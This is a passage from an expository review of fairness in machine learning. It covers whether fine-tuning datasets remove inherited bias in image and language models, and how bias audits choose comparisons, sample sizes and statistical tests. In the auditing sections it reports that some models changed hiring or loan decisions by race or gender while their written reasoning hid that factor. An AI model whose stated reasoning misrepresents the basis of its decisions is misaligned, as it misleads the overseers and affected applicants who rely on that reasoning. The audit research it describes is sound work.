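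Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained a model against the dialect bias itself in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They first had three models released in 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, rate 2,019 pairs of matched tweets for 12 traits. The models still rated African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when both versions of a tweet appeared together. Naming the dialect in the prompt also widened the gap. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the models' developers had dealt with open prejudice and left only the hidden kind.

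Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. The gap narrowed for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, as it had during fine-tuning. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap did not narrow consistently. An employer who fine-tuned a model this way and then used it to rank applicants could find that much of the bias remained, even though the engineers had correctly identified it and trained the model specifically to reduce it.

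## How large and how varied the dataset must be

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on tweets rated one at a time, and ten times as many such tweets might not have helped it rate tweets side by side. The survey's second condition, a "sufficiently large and complex" dataset, could mean that the data must cover a wide enough variety of situations, which was the gap here. It could also mean that there must be enough examples in total, or enough in the rarest combination of group and answer. An employer with 100,000 past applications can easily have enough data in one of these senses and far too little in another.

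### How rare combinations multiply

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond. A collection of 10,000 portraits with these rates and equal numbers of men and women would include 1,200 blond women and 100 blond men. Suppose an engineer also worries about age and glasses, and that in every group a tenth of the people are old and a tenth wear glasses (both figures are invented). The collection would then include about ten old blond men, one of them with glasses.

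| Attributes that matter | Combinations with the answer | Expected number in the rarest, among 10,000 random portraits | Random portraits needed for 100 in the rarest | Hand-picked portraits needed for 100 in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Gender, age | 8 | 10 | 100,000 | 800 |
| Gender, age, glasses | 16 | 1 | 1 million | 1,600 |
| Gender, age, glasses and another trait found in a tenth of people | 32 | 0.1 | 10 million | 3,200 |

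Each new attribute makes the required dataset ten times as large if portraits are collected at random, but only twice as large if they are hand-picked. Hand-picking requires knowing which attributes to select by. Even a hand-picked dataset eventually becomes large, since ten yes-or-no attributes and the answer form 2,048 combinations, which would take 204,800 portraits at 100 per combination.

However, a dataset may not need examples of every combination of traits. If a screening model penalises women and older people separately and the two penalties add up, examples that contradict each bias can correct both, even if few of them involve older women. But if the penalty for older women is larger than the sum of the two, only examples involving older women can correct the extra penalty.

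### The smallest group as the limit

There is a theoretical argument for counting the rarest group instead of the whole dataset. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, considered a classifier that learns from many examples of one class and few of the other, and then meets both equally often. They compared its error rate with that of the best possible classifier. For any learning algorithm, they proved, there are data on which

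expected extra error ≥ (1/600) × 1/n_min^(1/3)

Here n_min is the number of examples in the smaller class. The size of the larger class does not appear in the formula. Suppose an employer has records of a million rejected applicants and a hundred successful ones. To judge a new application, the model has to estimate which group it more closely resembles. Another million rejections would improve the model's estimate of what rejected applicants look like, which is already good, but not its estimate of what successful ones look like.

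The bound is tiny (below 0.02% for 1,000 examples), so the useful part is the rate. At that rate, halving the extra error takes eight times as many minority examples. Chatterji and colleagues also showed that a simple method achieves the same rate after undersampling, which means discarding the surplus majority examples.

They proved a similar limit for two groups in which the same features lead to the same answer, such as men and women whom an employer judges by one standard. This limit applies when the two groups' features barely overlap. If men's and women's applications look much alike, the men's records also help the model judge the women.

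Chatterji and colleagues collected published results that mostly fit the theory. On CelebA, undersampling discards 97% of the training pictures, because every group has to shrink to the size of the smallest, the blond men. A network trained on the rest still reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used all the pictures. On Waterbirds, undersampling did slightly better than the best such method, at 89.1% against 87.6%. The two clear exceptions were an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. Undersampling scored 53.1% on CIFAR-100 and 68.9% on MultiNLI, while the best methods scored 59.5% and 78.0%. The discarded majority examples must have contained something useful in both cases.

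The proof covers the worst case, in which an algorithm has no other knowledge of how the groups differ. A pre-trained model often has knowledge from elsewhere, so a small minority group may limit fine-tuning less than it limits training from scratch. Undersampling also requires someone to define the groups. Li and colleagues showed with pictures of cars that balancing the groups for one shortcut can make a model worse at handling another.

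### Varying size and composition separately

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky separately varied the size and composition of the image dataset used for fine-tuning. They made a strongly biased starting model by training a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA. For comparison, they trained three control models to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 CelebA photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

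For seven of the 11 attributes, the model pre-trained on gender recognition ended up no more biased than the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased.

Two properties of the task helped predict which attributes inherited the bias. The first was correlation level, the researchers' term for women's share of the photographs that show the attribute. The further this share was from half, the more a model gained by continuing to rely on gender. The second was salience, or how easy the attribute is to learn compared with gender. To measure it, the researchers trained a model on pictures in which gender and the attribute always went together, then checked which it had learned better. Inheritance was more likely when gender was easier to learn. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise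 and come from only 22 observations on 11 attributes. The effect of correlation level was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85.

To test the third factor, size, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with between 16 and 8,192 photographs, and then with all 130,000 or so. For earrings, the biased and control models had about the same false-positive-rate difference from around 512 photographs onwards. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly tied to gender, the models needed around 4,096. An engineer who relied on the earrings result would have used far too few photographs to correct the bias for bags under the eyes.

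The models converged on the same nonzero level of bias, so convergence did not make them fair. Adding photographs replaced the starting model's bias with that of the fine-tuning data, much as in the logistic regression example.

More data did not always reduce inheritance either. In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using the half of the pictures in which the objects best predicted a person's gender. When they increased the number of pictures from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap between the model with the gendered start and its control grew. They suspect the data were so skewed that the shortcut remained useful.

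Changing the composition was more effective. The researchers kept the number of photographs at 1,024 and changed only the share of women among the people with bags under their eyes. They did this either by replacing some photographs with others of the right kind, as if they had collected new data, or by reweighting the photographs they already had. In the test photographs, the share was always 20%. The results below are for MoCo, a publicly available pre-trained model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

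| Women's share of positive examples in fine-tuning | AUC, new photographs | False-positive-rate difference, new photographs | AUC, reweighting | False-positive-rate difference, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A negative difference means the model wrongly detected bags under men's eyes more often than under women's. Moving from 20% to 30% cut the difference by about two fifths without lowering AUC. At 40% the difference had almost disappeared, although the data was still skewed towards men. Some of the loss in AUC may not be a real loss, because gender helps predict the answer in test photographs with a 20% share.

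With only 128 photographs, the composition had to change more to have the same effect. The pattern was also less regular in COCO, but the best results were just as good. Fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures in which the women's share of chairs was 40% instead of 20% moved the false-positive-rate difference from −0.024 to −0.002, with AUC unchanged at 0.84.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, where the training data contain far more examples of one form of an object than another. In their example, a model trained on pump bottles of soap may fail to recognise a bar, which is more common in poorer households. They tested this with Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from countries and incomes around the world. They fine-tuned on 128 pictures of 15 kinds of object, with 90% of the pictures from COCO, which draws mostly on richer places, and 10% from Dollar Street.

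A model pre-trained on ImageNet then had an accuracy of 8.4% on Dollar Street, and one pre-trained on a more geographically diverse collection had 13.1%. When the researchers raised Dollar Street's share to 20%, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%. That change of about 13 pictures improved accuracy more than switching to the more diverse pre-training collection did. All three accuracies are low, though, even though the researchers counted an answer as correct if the object was among the model's top five guesses.

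These experiments are good evidence that composition matters more than size, at least within the range the researchers tried. The experiments used a single network design, and in most of them the starting model had never learned the task it was later tested on. The survey's claim, however, is about repairing a model that already does the task.

### What small datasets achieved

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA with fine-tuning it on only 64 pictures. To build each small set, they took photographs of women and used an image editor to give each woman the opposite hair colour, blond or not blond. Half of the 64 pictures were originals and half were edited copies. Fine-tuned on all of CelebA, CLIP was hardly more robust than a network trained from scratch with similar accuracy, meaning that its worst-group accuracy was not much higher. Fine-tuning on the 64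 pictures made CLIP both accurate and much more robust. This result is an average over 64 random sets, so it does not depend on a lucky choice of pictures.

The pairs worked because the two pictures in each pair differed only in hair colour. Age, hairstyle and the person's other traits were equally common among blond and non-blond examples, so none of them could predict the answer. CLIP had also already learned a great deal about faces and hair, which mattered too. The researchers started from a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so CLIP could do the task to some extent before it was trained on any of the 64 pictures. Networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data were robust too, but far less accurate, even with many more examples.

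Building this dataset required knowing the core feature and how to change it without changing anything else, but it did not require a list of the shortcuts, because the pairs neutralised all the other attributes at once. This is an exception to the rule that a dataset must target a named bias. The method suits tasks like identifying hair colour, where the core feature occupies a definite region of the picture. An employer who wanted to do the same with résumés would have to change an applicant's ability to write software and leave the rest of the résumé intact, which is hardly possible because the rest of the résumé is the evidence of that ability.

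Using only pictures of women is riskier than it looks from the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this to show that a dataset need not be diverse, and CLIP did generalize to men better than networks trained from scratch. But gender never varied in these pictures, and under the earlier theorem on logistic regression, fine-tuning cannot fully correct the weight of a feature that never varies. The experiment shows how to avoid picking up CelebA's bias during fine-tuning. If CLIP had already associated being male with not being blond, fine-tuning on pictures of women might have left that association in place.

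The small dataset that the survey cites for language models comes from Gira, Zhang and Lee's *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022). They trained GPT-2 on 3,680 sentences from two existing collections, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. WinoBias mentions occupations with masculine and feminine pronouns equally often. From CrowS-Pairs, they used both sentences of each pair, the one with the stereotype and the one about a different group. Solaiman and Dennison had already shown that a small curated dataset could improve GPT-3, but they had retrained the whole model. Gira and colleagues froze almost all of GPT-2. Their best version changed 0.66% of its weights, those that rescale the activity in each layer and those that represent a word's position in the text.

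| Weights changed | Stereotype score, all categories | Stereotype score, gender | Stereotype score, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 62.7 | 60.4 |
| Scaling weights (0.03%) | 61.2 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Scaling and position weights (0.66%) | 61.0 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| The same, plus word representations (32%) | 60.9 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| All | 61.4 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

These are averages of ten runs on StereoSet, where 50 is ideal. The survey is right that the small change was enough to make GPT-2 fairer, but the improvement was also small. The best version moved the score less than a tenth of the way from 61.9 to 50. The gains were largest for profession and gender, which WinoBias targets directly. The score for race got slightly worse, although CrowS-Pairs includes sentences about race. When the researchers also retrained the word representations, the same sentences made gender bias worse than it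 was before fine-tuning. So the effect of a dataset depends on which weights are trained on it. Gira and colleagues did not vary the number of sentences and left the question of how much data is necessary to future work.

The knowledge of the bias came from other researchers, who had already decided which stereotypes to write sentences about. A stereotype missing from both of their collections would have had no counterexamples in the training data.

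The smallest datasets of all are those of Penzel, Stein and Denzler, in *Reducing Bias in Pre-Trained Models by Tuning While Penalizing Change*. They repaired finished image classifiers with between one and 32 pictures. Each of these pictures contradicted a bias that the researchers had already detected, and the classifier got each of them wrong. Training on so few pictures can easily ruin a network, so they kept the original weights θ fixed and learned a correction θ′ that starts at zero, by minimising

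L(f(x; θ + θ′), y) + λ‖θ′‖

The first term is the ordinary loss on the counterexamples. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, and λ sets its strength. Training stops as soon as the model gets all the pictures right.

One of their tests, on skin cancer, used a public archive of skin photographs. About 10,000 of its pictures of harmless moles in children show large coloured patches, which doctors had used to cover neighbouring spots. No melanoma in the training set had such a patch, so a network could learn that a patch means a harmless mole. When the researchers pasted patches onto pictures of melanomas, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.1%. Fine-tuning on a single melanoma with a patch recovered, on average, part of the loss. With larger batches of pictures, ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well if they stopped it at the same point, but another 50 steps made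 the network less accurate than before the repair.

Overfitting is a particular danger with a set of only counterexamples because the set contains a new shortcut. In the CelebA test, all the training pictures of blond people showed women, and the researchers repaired the network with pictures of blond men only, so the right answer was always "blond". A network that trained on these pictures for long enough could learn to call every man, or even everyone, blond. A similar problem may have occurred with Waterbirds, where ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy but lowered the average accuracy across the two kinds of bird by up to 10 points. Penzel and colleagues' penalty prevented such a drop.

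### Balanced data that did not help

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SWiFT* that fine-tuning on a dataset with equal groups often fails to repair a biased model, so the right counterexamples are not all that matters. They trained networks to diagnose melanoma from skin photographs and a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, then fine-tuned them on balanced sets of pictures held back from training. To build each set, they kept every picture from the smaller group and sampled the larger group down to the same size, with the same proportion of each diagnosis. The sets ranged from about 3,600 pictures for skin tone to about 15,000 for gender in X-rays.

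The table gives the ResNet-50 networks' results on pictures from other collections, measured by equalised odds difference. This measure combines the gaps between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, so lower is better.

| Attribute and test collection | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data | SWiFT on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
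| Skin tone, DDI | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Gender, Atlas (skin) | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Gender, PAD (skin) | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Gender, CheXpert (X-ray) | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Gender, NIH (X-ray) | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Age, CheXpert (X-ray) | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Age, NIH (X-ray) | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.062 |

Yan and colleagues repeated these experiments with a second network design for each task, making 16 comparisons in total. Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data narrowed the gap in six, widened it in nine and left it unchanged in one. Most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude that balancing achieved little than that it did harm. The skin tone results are the most worrying because the gap widened in all four comparisons.

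SWiFT, the method they propose, narrowed the gap in 15 of the 16 comparisons with the same balanced data. It first estimates how much each weight contributes to the bias and how much it contributes to the diagnosis. The ratio of the two gives each weight a number between 0 and 1:

M = |tanh(bias importance / prediction importance)|

Training multiplies each weight's step by M, so weights that matter mainly for the bias change most. The quantity it minimises is

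β × prediction loss + (1 − β) × bias measure

with β small at first, to give priority to fairness. In a second stage, the method freezes these layers, sets the most bias-related weights of the final layer to zero and retrains that layer, now with β close to 1.

The dataset alone cannot explain whether fine-tuning reduces bias, although the survey calls it the "driving factor". In these experiments, two procedures used the same dataset and only one worked consistently. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model only to the extent that it gets answers wrong, and an already trained model may get most of the balanced pictures right while still treating the groups differently. SWiFT measures the gap between groups directly and can keep reducing it. Adding a bias measure was not always enough, though. When the researchers retrained all the weights with such a measure but without SWiFT's mask, the gap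 for skin tone on DDI was 0.128, still wider than before retraining.

SWiFT also needed relatively little data. With a fifth of the balanced set for skin tone, about 700 pictures, it improved on the original model in both fairness and AUC. The gains levelled off at about 1,400 pictures, or about 3% of the 45,000 used for the original training. However, the difference between groups in demographic parity grew in three of the 16 comparisons. The networks were also poor at diagnosing skin cancer in the two collections with skin tone labels. On Fitzpatrick-17k, SWiFT raised AUC from 0.586 to 0.668, which is still far too low for clinical use.

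These results seem to conflict with Wang and Russakovsky's, where a modest change in composition removed most of a bias. The most likely reason is that Wang and Russakovsky's models learned the task for the first time from the adjusted data, while Yan and colleagues' had already learned it, bias included, over as many as 200 passes through a much larger set. The survey describes the second case. Yan and colleagues' tests were also harder, because the pictures came from different collections.

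### Making the missing examples

An engineer who lacks counterexamples can give more weight to the few in the data, collect new ones, edit existing examples or generate text.

Reweighting takes the least effort but adds no information. In the eye-bag experiment it worked less well than adding new photographs, leaving a difference of −0.34 compared with −0.27. If the data contain only one old blond man with glasses, giving him a weight of 50 still leaves the model with a single such face to learn from, and if they contain none, reweighting can't help. Chatterji and colleagues also cite findings that reweighting has little effect in very large networks, which can fit every training example whatever its weight. Steed and colleagues found with online biographies that balancing the wrong thing doesn't help either.

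Collecting examples adds real variety, but at CelebA's rates a photographer has to look through 50 men to find a blond one. In medicine, each new picture may also need a specialist's diagnosis. Wang and Russakovsky add that data collection can exploit people and invade their privacy. The new examples may also differ from the old ones in some way unrelated to the group. Penzel and colleagues trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue slides from four hospitals, and its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 78.6% on slides from a fifth. If an engineer took all the missing examples from one new hospital, the network could learn to use the look of that hospital's slides as a shortcut.

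Editing solves this problem if it leaves everything else in the picture unchanged. The editor that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used often changed skin tone and eye colour along with the hair. If they had kept those changes, the blond examples might have had lighter skin on average, and the dataset would have introduced a racial shortcut while removing others. They therefore used a map of each picture to discard every change outside the hair. Such faults can do damage without being common, as Alavi's experiment with wrongly pasted birds showed. Parraga and colleagues warn that generated counterexamples can also be too extreme to resemble anything in the real data.

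The simplest technique for text is to replace one group's words with another's by rule, such as "he" with "she". This can produce absurd results, such as turning a sentence about a pregnant woman into one about a pregnant man. Other results read well but leave part of the bias in place. For example, swapping the names and pronouns in Keita and colleagues' résumés would not have changed the more assertive wording in the men's versions. A language model could rewrite the whole résumé, but it might describe women's achievements more modestly because of the same stereotype the engineer wants to remove. The new text must also contradict the bias and not merely mention the group, which may be why Barnhart and colleagues' translations into African American English had so little effect.

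### Why the dataset condition depends on diagnosis

A dataset needs enough correctly labelled examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, in situations like those where the model will be used. Extra examples help to the extent that they include more of these. Sixty-four well-chosen pictures improved robustness more than all of CelebA did, while ten times as many skewed COCO pictures made an inherited bias stand out more. The survey's condition, taken literally, is therefore wrong about size. "Complex" is more accurate, if it means that the counterexamples vary in everything except the feature at issue. Even such a dataset may fail if the training procedure responds only to wrong answers, as happened with skin tone.

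An employer can count 100,000 applications without knowing anything about bias, but to count the counterexamples it must suspect a particular shortcut and label the applications for it. If the shortcut is the word "women's", the relevant number is how many good engineers have that word on their résumés. The number is different if the shortcut is a dialect, so the same dataset may be ample for correcting one bias and useless for the other. In most cases, nobody can tell whether a dataset is sufficient until they know which bias it has to correct, so awareness and data are not as separate as the survey presents them.

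With edited pairs, the engineer needs to understand only the task, not the bias, provided someone can isolate the core feature. Broad data may also contain the right counterexamples by luck. In either case, the engineer still has to decide how many examples to use, and that number depends on the bias. With the same photo collection and the same network, it was about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

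## How a bias audit finds a problem and what it can miss

A bias audit is meant to show which biases a model has and how large they are. Much of its value depends on choices the auditor makes before running the model.

### Choosing what to compare

The audit task should match the model's real task as closely as possible, including the instructions and the form of the answer, because the task's design can change the measured bias. In Kondapally and colleagues' dialect experiment, the gap in the model's ratings grew when two tweets appeared side by side.

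An auditor can get comparable inputs in two ways. One is to take real applications and compare the model's decisions on men and women. This captures every difference between the two sets of applications, including wording, but some of the gap in decisions may reflect qualifications. The other is to write two versions of each application that differ only in the attribute, for example by changing the name and pronouns. A systematic difference in the decisions must then come from that change. But the rest of the wording is the same in both versions, so the audit will miss any penalty for a less assertive style like that of the women's résumés in Keita and colleagues' study. An employer may need both kinds of audit.

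Testing profiles with no name also helps. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight language models on invented profiles with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite and others common. One of the models, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored profiles 2.7 points lower with an elite surname than with no name, and 3.3 points lower with a common one. Comparing only elite and common surnames would have shown a gap of about half a point and missed the larger drop that occurred with either kind of surname.

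To compare false-positive rates, an auditor needs trustworthy records of who was qualified. These records are not needed for comparing paired versions of an application, because two otherwise identical applicants deserve the same decision whether or not they are qualified.

### How many cases an audit needs

Chance alone can produce a gap between groups. In the invented screening example at the start, the model wrongly advanced 20% of 120 unqualified men and 10% of 60 unqualified women. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point difference runs from about −0.4 to 20.4 points, so the data are just compatible with no difference. The interval for the 18-point gap in demographic parity runs from about 7 to 29 points and excludes zero, partly because that comparison uses all 300 applicants.

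To choose a sample size, the auditor decides on the smallest gap worth detecting, the significance level (the risk of a false alarm when there is no gap) and the power (the chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size). For two separate groups with acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

At 5% significance and 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 53% then requires 7.85 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 4,350 cases per group. Detecting a gap half as large would require about four times as many.

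Pairs need far fewer cases because each applicant serves as their own comparison. Only the pairs in which the decision flips provide evidence of a difference. If ψ is the share of pairs that flip and d is the gap, the number of pairs is approximately

n = (z_α √ψ + z_β √(ψ − d²))² / d²

Suppose 10% of decisions flip, 6.5% in favour of women and 3.5% in favour of men. The gap is again 3 points, but detecting it takes only about 870 pairs, or 1,740 decisions, compared with 8,700 decisions in the unpaired design.

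The saving shrinks as flips become more common. If 20% of decisions flip, detecting the same gap takes about 1,740 pairs. Some flips may have nothing to do with the attribute, because language models usually generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Random flips tend to cancel out and don't create a gap, but they increase the number of pairs needed. An auditor can estimate how common they are by running some unaltered applications twice.

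### Testing many factors

An employer who tests 50 irrelevant factors at 5% significance should expect two or three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.1%. At that level, the first paired example needs about 1,900 pairs instead of 870.

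Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next smallest with 0.05/49 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With a large enough sample, though, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) used Holm's method to compare four models' summaries of 1,018 political news reports. Gemini's summaries leaned further towards right-wing coverage than those of the other three, and the differences were statistically significant, but they were only 0.003 to 0.005 on a measure of textual similarity whose maximum is 1.

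A gap may fail to reach statistical significance only because the sample was too small. To show that a gap is negligible, an auditor can use an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance and checks whether the gap lies reliably inside it. Abdullah X set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations for the difference between elite and common surnames, and five of the eight models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no detectable preference for elite surnames, but their results were too imprecise to rule one out. An ordinary significance test would not have distinguished these two models from the five that passed.

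### An audit that proposes its own hypotheses

In most audits, a person decides which factors to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the factors and automated the rest of the audit. They audited seven language models on three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview (1,336 inputs), approving loans (2,500) and admitting students to university (1,500).

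The software sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions about them, and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. For each factor, it writes one instruction for making the factor more prominent and another for making it less prominent. A second model follows these instructions to produce two versions of each input. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for unintended changes. This step eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.

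The audited model then decides on both versions, and the software applies McNemar's test, which uses only the flipped pairs. If b pairs flip in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If 65 of 1,000 pairs flip in favour of women and 35 flip in favour of men, the statistic is 900/100 = 9 and the p-value is about 0.003. This result would be convincing if gender were the only factor tested, but it would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001 for 50 factors. Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested between 30 and 190 factors per model.

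To save money, the audit starts with 200 inputs and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence is overwhelming. The threshold for this is very strict at first, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. The audit also abandons a factor if its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. These rules saved about a third of the cost of full testing.

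The software also checks the model's written reasoning, and discards a factor if the reasoning cites it as a consideration in more than 30% of the flipped pairs. This is meant to find biases that someone reading the reasoning would miss. In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was inconsistent with his job and could indicate fraud, and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model wrote that the income was strong and approved the loan.

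The table gives the biases that passed every check, in percentage points of acceptance.

| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Five models favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 | Five favoured Black applicants, by 2.7 to 5.1 | One favoured Spanish speakers, by 4.0 |
| Loans | Five favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 | Two favoured minority applicants, by 2.0 to 6.0 | Three favoured fluent English, by 2.1 to 4.8; two favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 to 4.4 |
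| University admission | Three favoured women, by 2.6 to 6.0 | Four favoured minority applicants, by 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

The gender and race results in hiring match what other researchers had found by hand on the same résumés. The language and tone results were new. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word "bias" descriptively for all of these results and leave it to the user to decide which are unfair. A lender may struggle to justify preferring a formal tone when the finances are identical. Spanish could be useful in some jobs, though the job description here didn't ask for it.

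The paper also gives 95% confidence intervals for 52 detected biases, and 17 of these intervals include zero even though every one of the biases had passed a strict test. This is probably because the intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent samples. It ignores the pairing and so makes the estimates look less certain than they are.

### What the automated audit cannot find

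The audit cannot find a bias tied to a factor that neither the language model nor a person proposes. If the 30 inputs were a random sample, a trait found in 1% of applicants would have only a 26% chance of appearing in any of them. The language model might still propose the trait from general knowledge, and users can add factors. But a language model trained on much the same text as the audited models may miss the same things they do. It may also propose gender and age as separate factors, but not the possibility that an audited model treats older women worse than either factor alone would predict.

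Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the audit could detect bias by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain loan applicants. The audit caught 34 of 40 hidden biases and got the direction right every time. However, they chose these biases from factors the software had already proposed, so the result doesn't show how often the software would propose the right factor.

A single audit run can also miss a bias that other runs detect. In five runs of the loan task on one model, the audit detected gender bias every time but a preference for minority applicants only twice. For hiring, the researchers measured the effects of nine factors on the full set of inputs. The five factors the audit had not flagged had an average effect of 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points for the four it had flagged. Some of the unflagged factors, such as education, are legitimate qualifications,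 but the comparison shows that a factor the audit does not flag may still affect decisions.

It is a mistake for a fairness audit to discard factors that appear in a model's reasoning. If a model rejects an applicant because of ethnicity, the applicant is no better off when ethnicity appears in that reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast had no listed biases in university admissions, largely because demographic factors appear in its reasoning so often that the software dropped 87% of the candidate factors. An employer could use the same software but keep those factors in the results.

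### Benchmarks, realistic tasks and word associations

The easiest audit to run uses a fixed benchmark, a set of questions that anyone can put to any model. BBQ, one of the best known, asks about people from different social groups. Some of its questions give too little information to answer, so choosing either person suggests a stereotype. Others give enough information to determine the answer.

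A model can do well on questions with one correct answer and badly on ambiguous ones. *Bias after Prompting* compares the two on WinoBias, which tests whom a pronoun refers to. When the sentence allowed either of two occupations, changing the pronoun's gender shifted how often Llama 3 8B chose an occupation by an average of 46 percentage points. When the sentence had only one correct reading, the difference was under 6 points. In both cases, the model first saw a few worked examples. An employer whose applicants are often hard to separate on merit should give more weight to the ambiguous questions.

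A benchmark score also combines a model's general leaning with the effect of each question's wording. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, try to separate them by assuming that

observed preference = general leaning + evidence in the question + noise

where the preference and the leaning are the logarithms of the odds of each answer. With many questions, they can estimate the leaning, which is the same for all of them. The estimate is only as good as the values they assign to the evidence in each question.

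Realistic tasks can reveal biases that simpler tests miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés with names typical of different groups and told them not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, while keeping the instructions against discrimination. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

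The effects of such details were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The biases consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description. A college affiliation was enough to produce a racial gap when the résumé contained no name. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender changed, but neither one appeared in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning did not reveal the bias.

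One reason may be that a yes-or-no audit can detect bias only when some candidates are close to the borderline. If a model accepts nearly everyone, a small penalty for one group changes few decisions. Karvonen and Marks had the opposite problem when Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates under the top-10% rule, so they had to use an older version of Claude for that test. An auditor should therefore use about the same acceptance rate as the employer will.

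Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps of 3 to 5 points in hiring, smaller than the 6 to 12 points Karvonen and Marks found with the same résumés. Arcuschin's team suggests the gaps were smaller because their models always reasoned before deciding. Even realistic audits can therefore produce different estimates of the size of a bias, and the most relevant audit for an employer is the one whose prompts are closest to the employer's own.

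Association tests look for stereotypes that a model avoids stating openly. They imitate the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) introduced versions for language models and reported implicit bias in models that looked unbiased on existing benchmarks. In one test, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to put a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is

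share of career words given "Ben" + share of family words given "Julia" − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means it had no overall preference, and −1 means it went against the stereotype every time.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 15 stereotypes with and without step-by-step reasoning:

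| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

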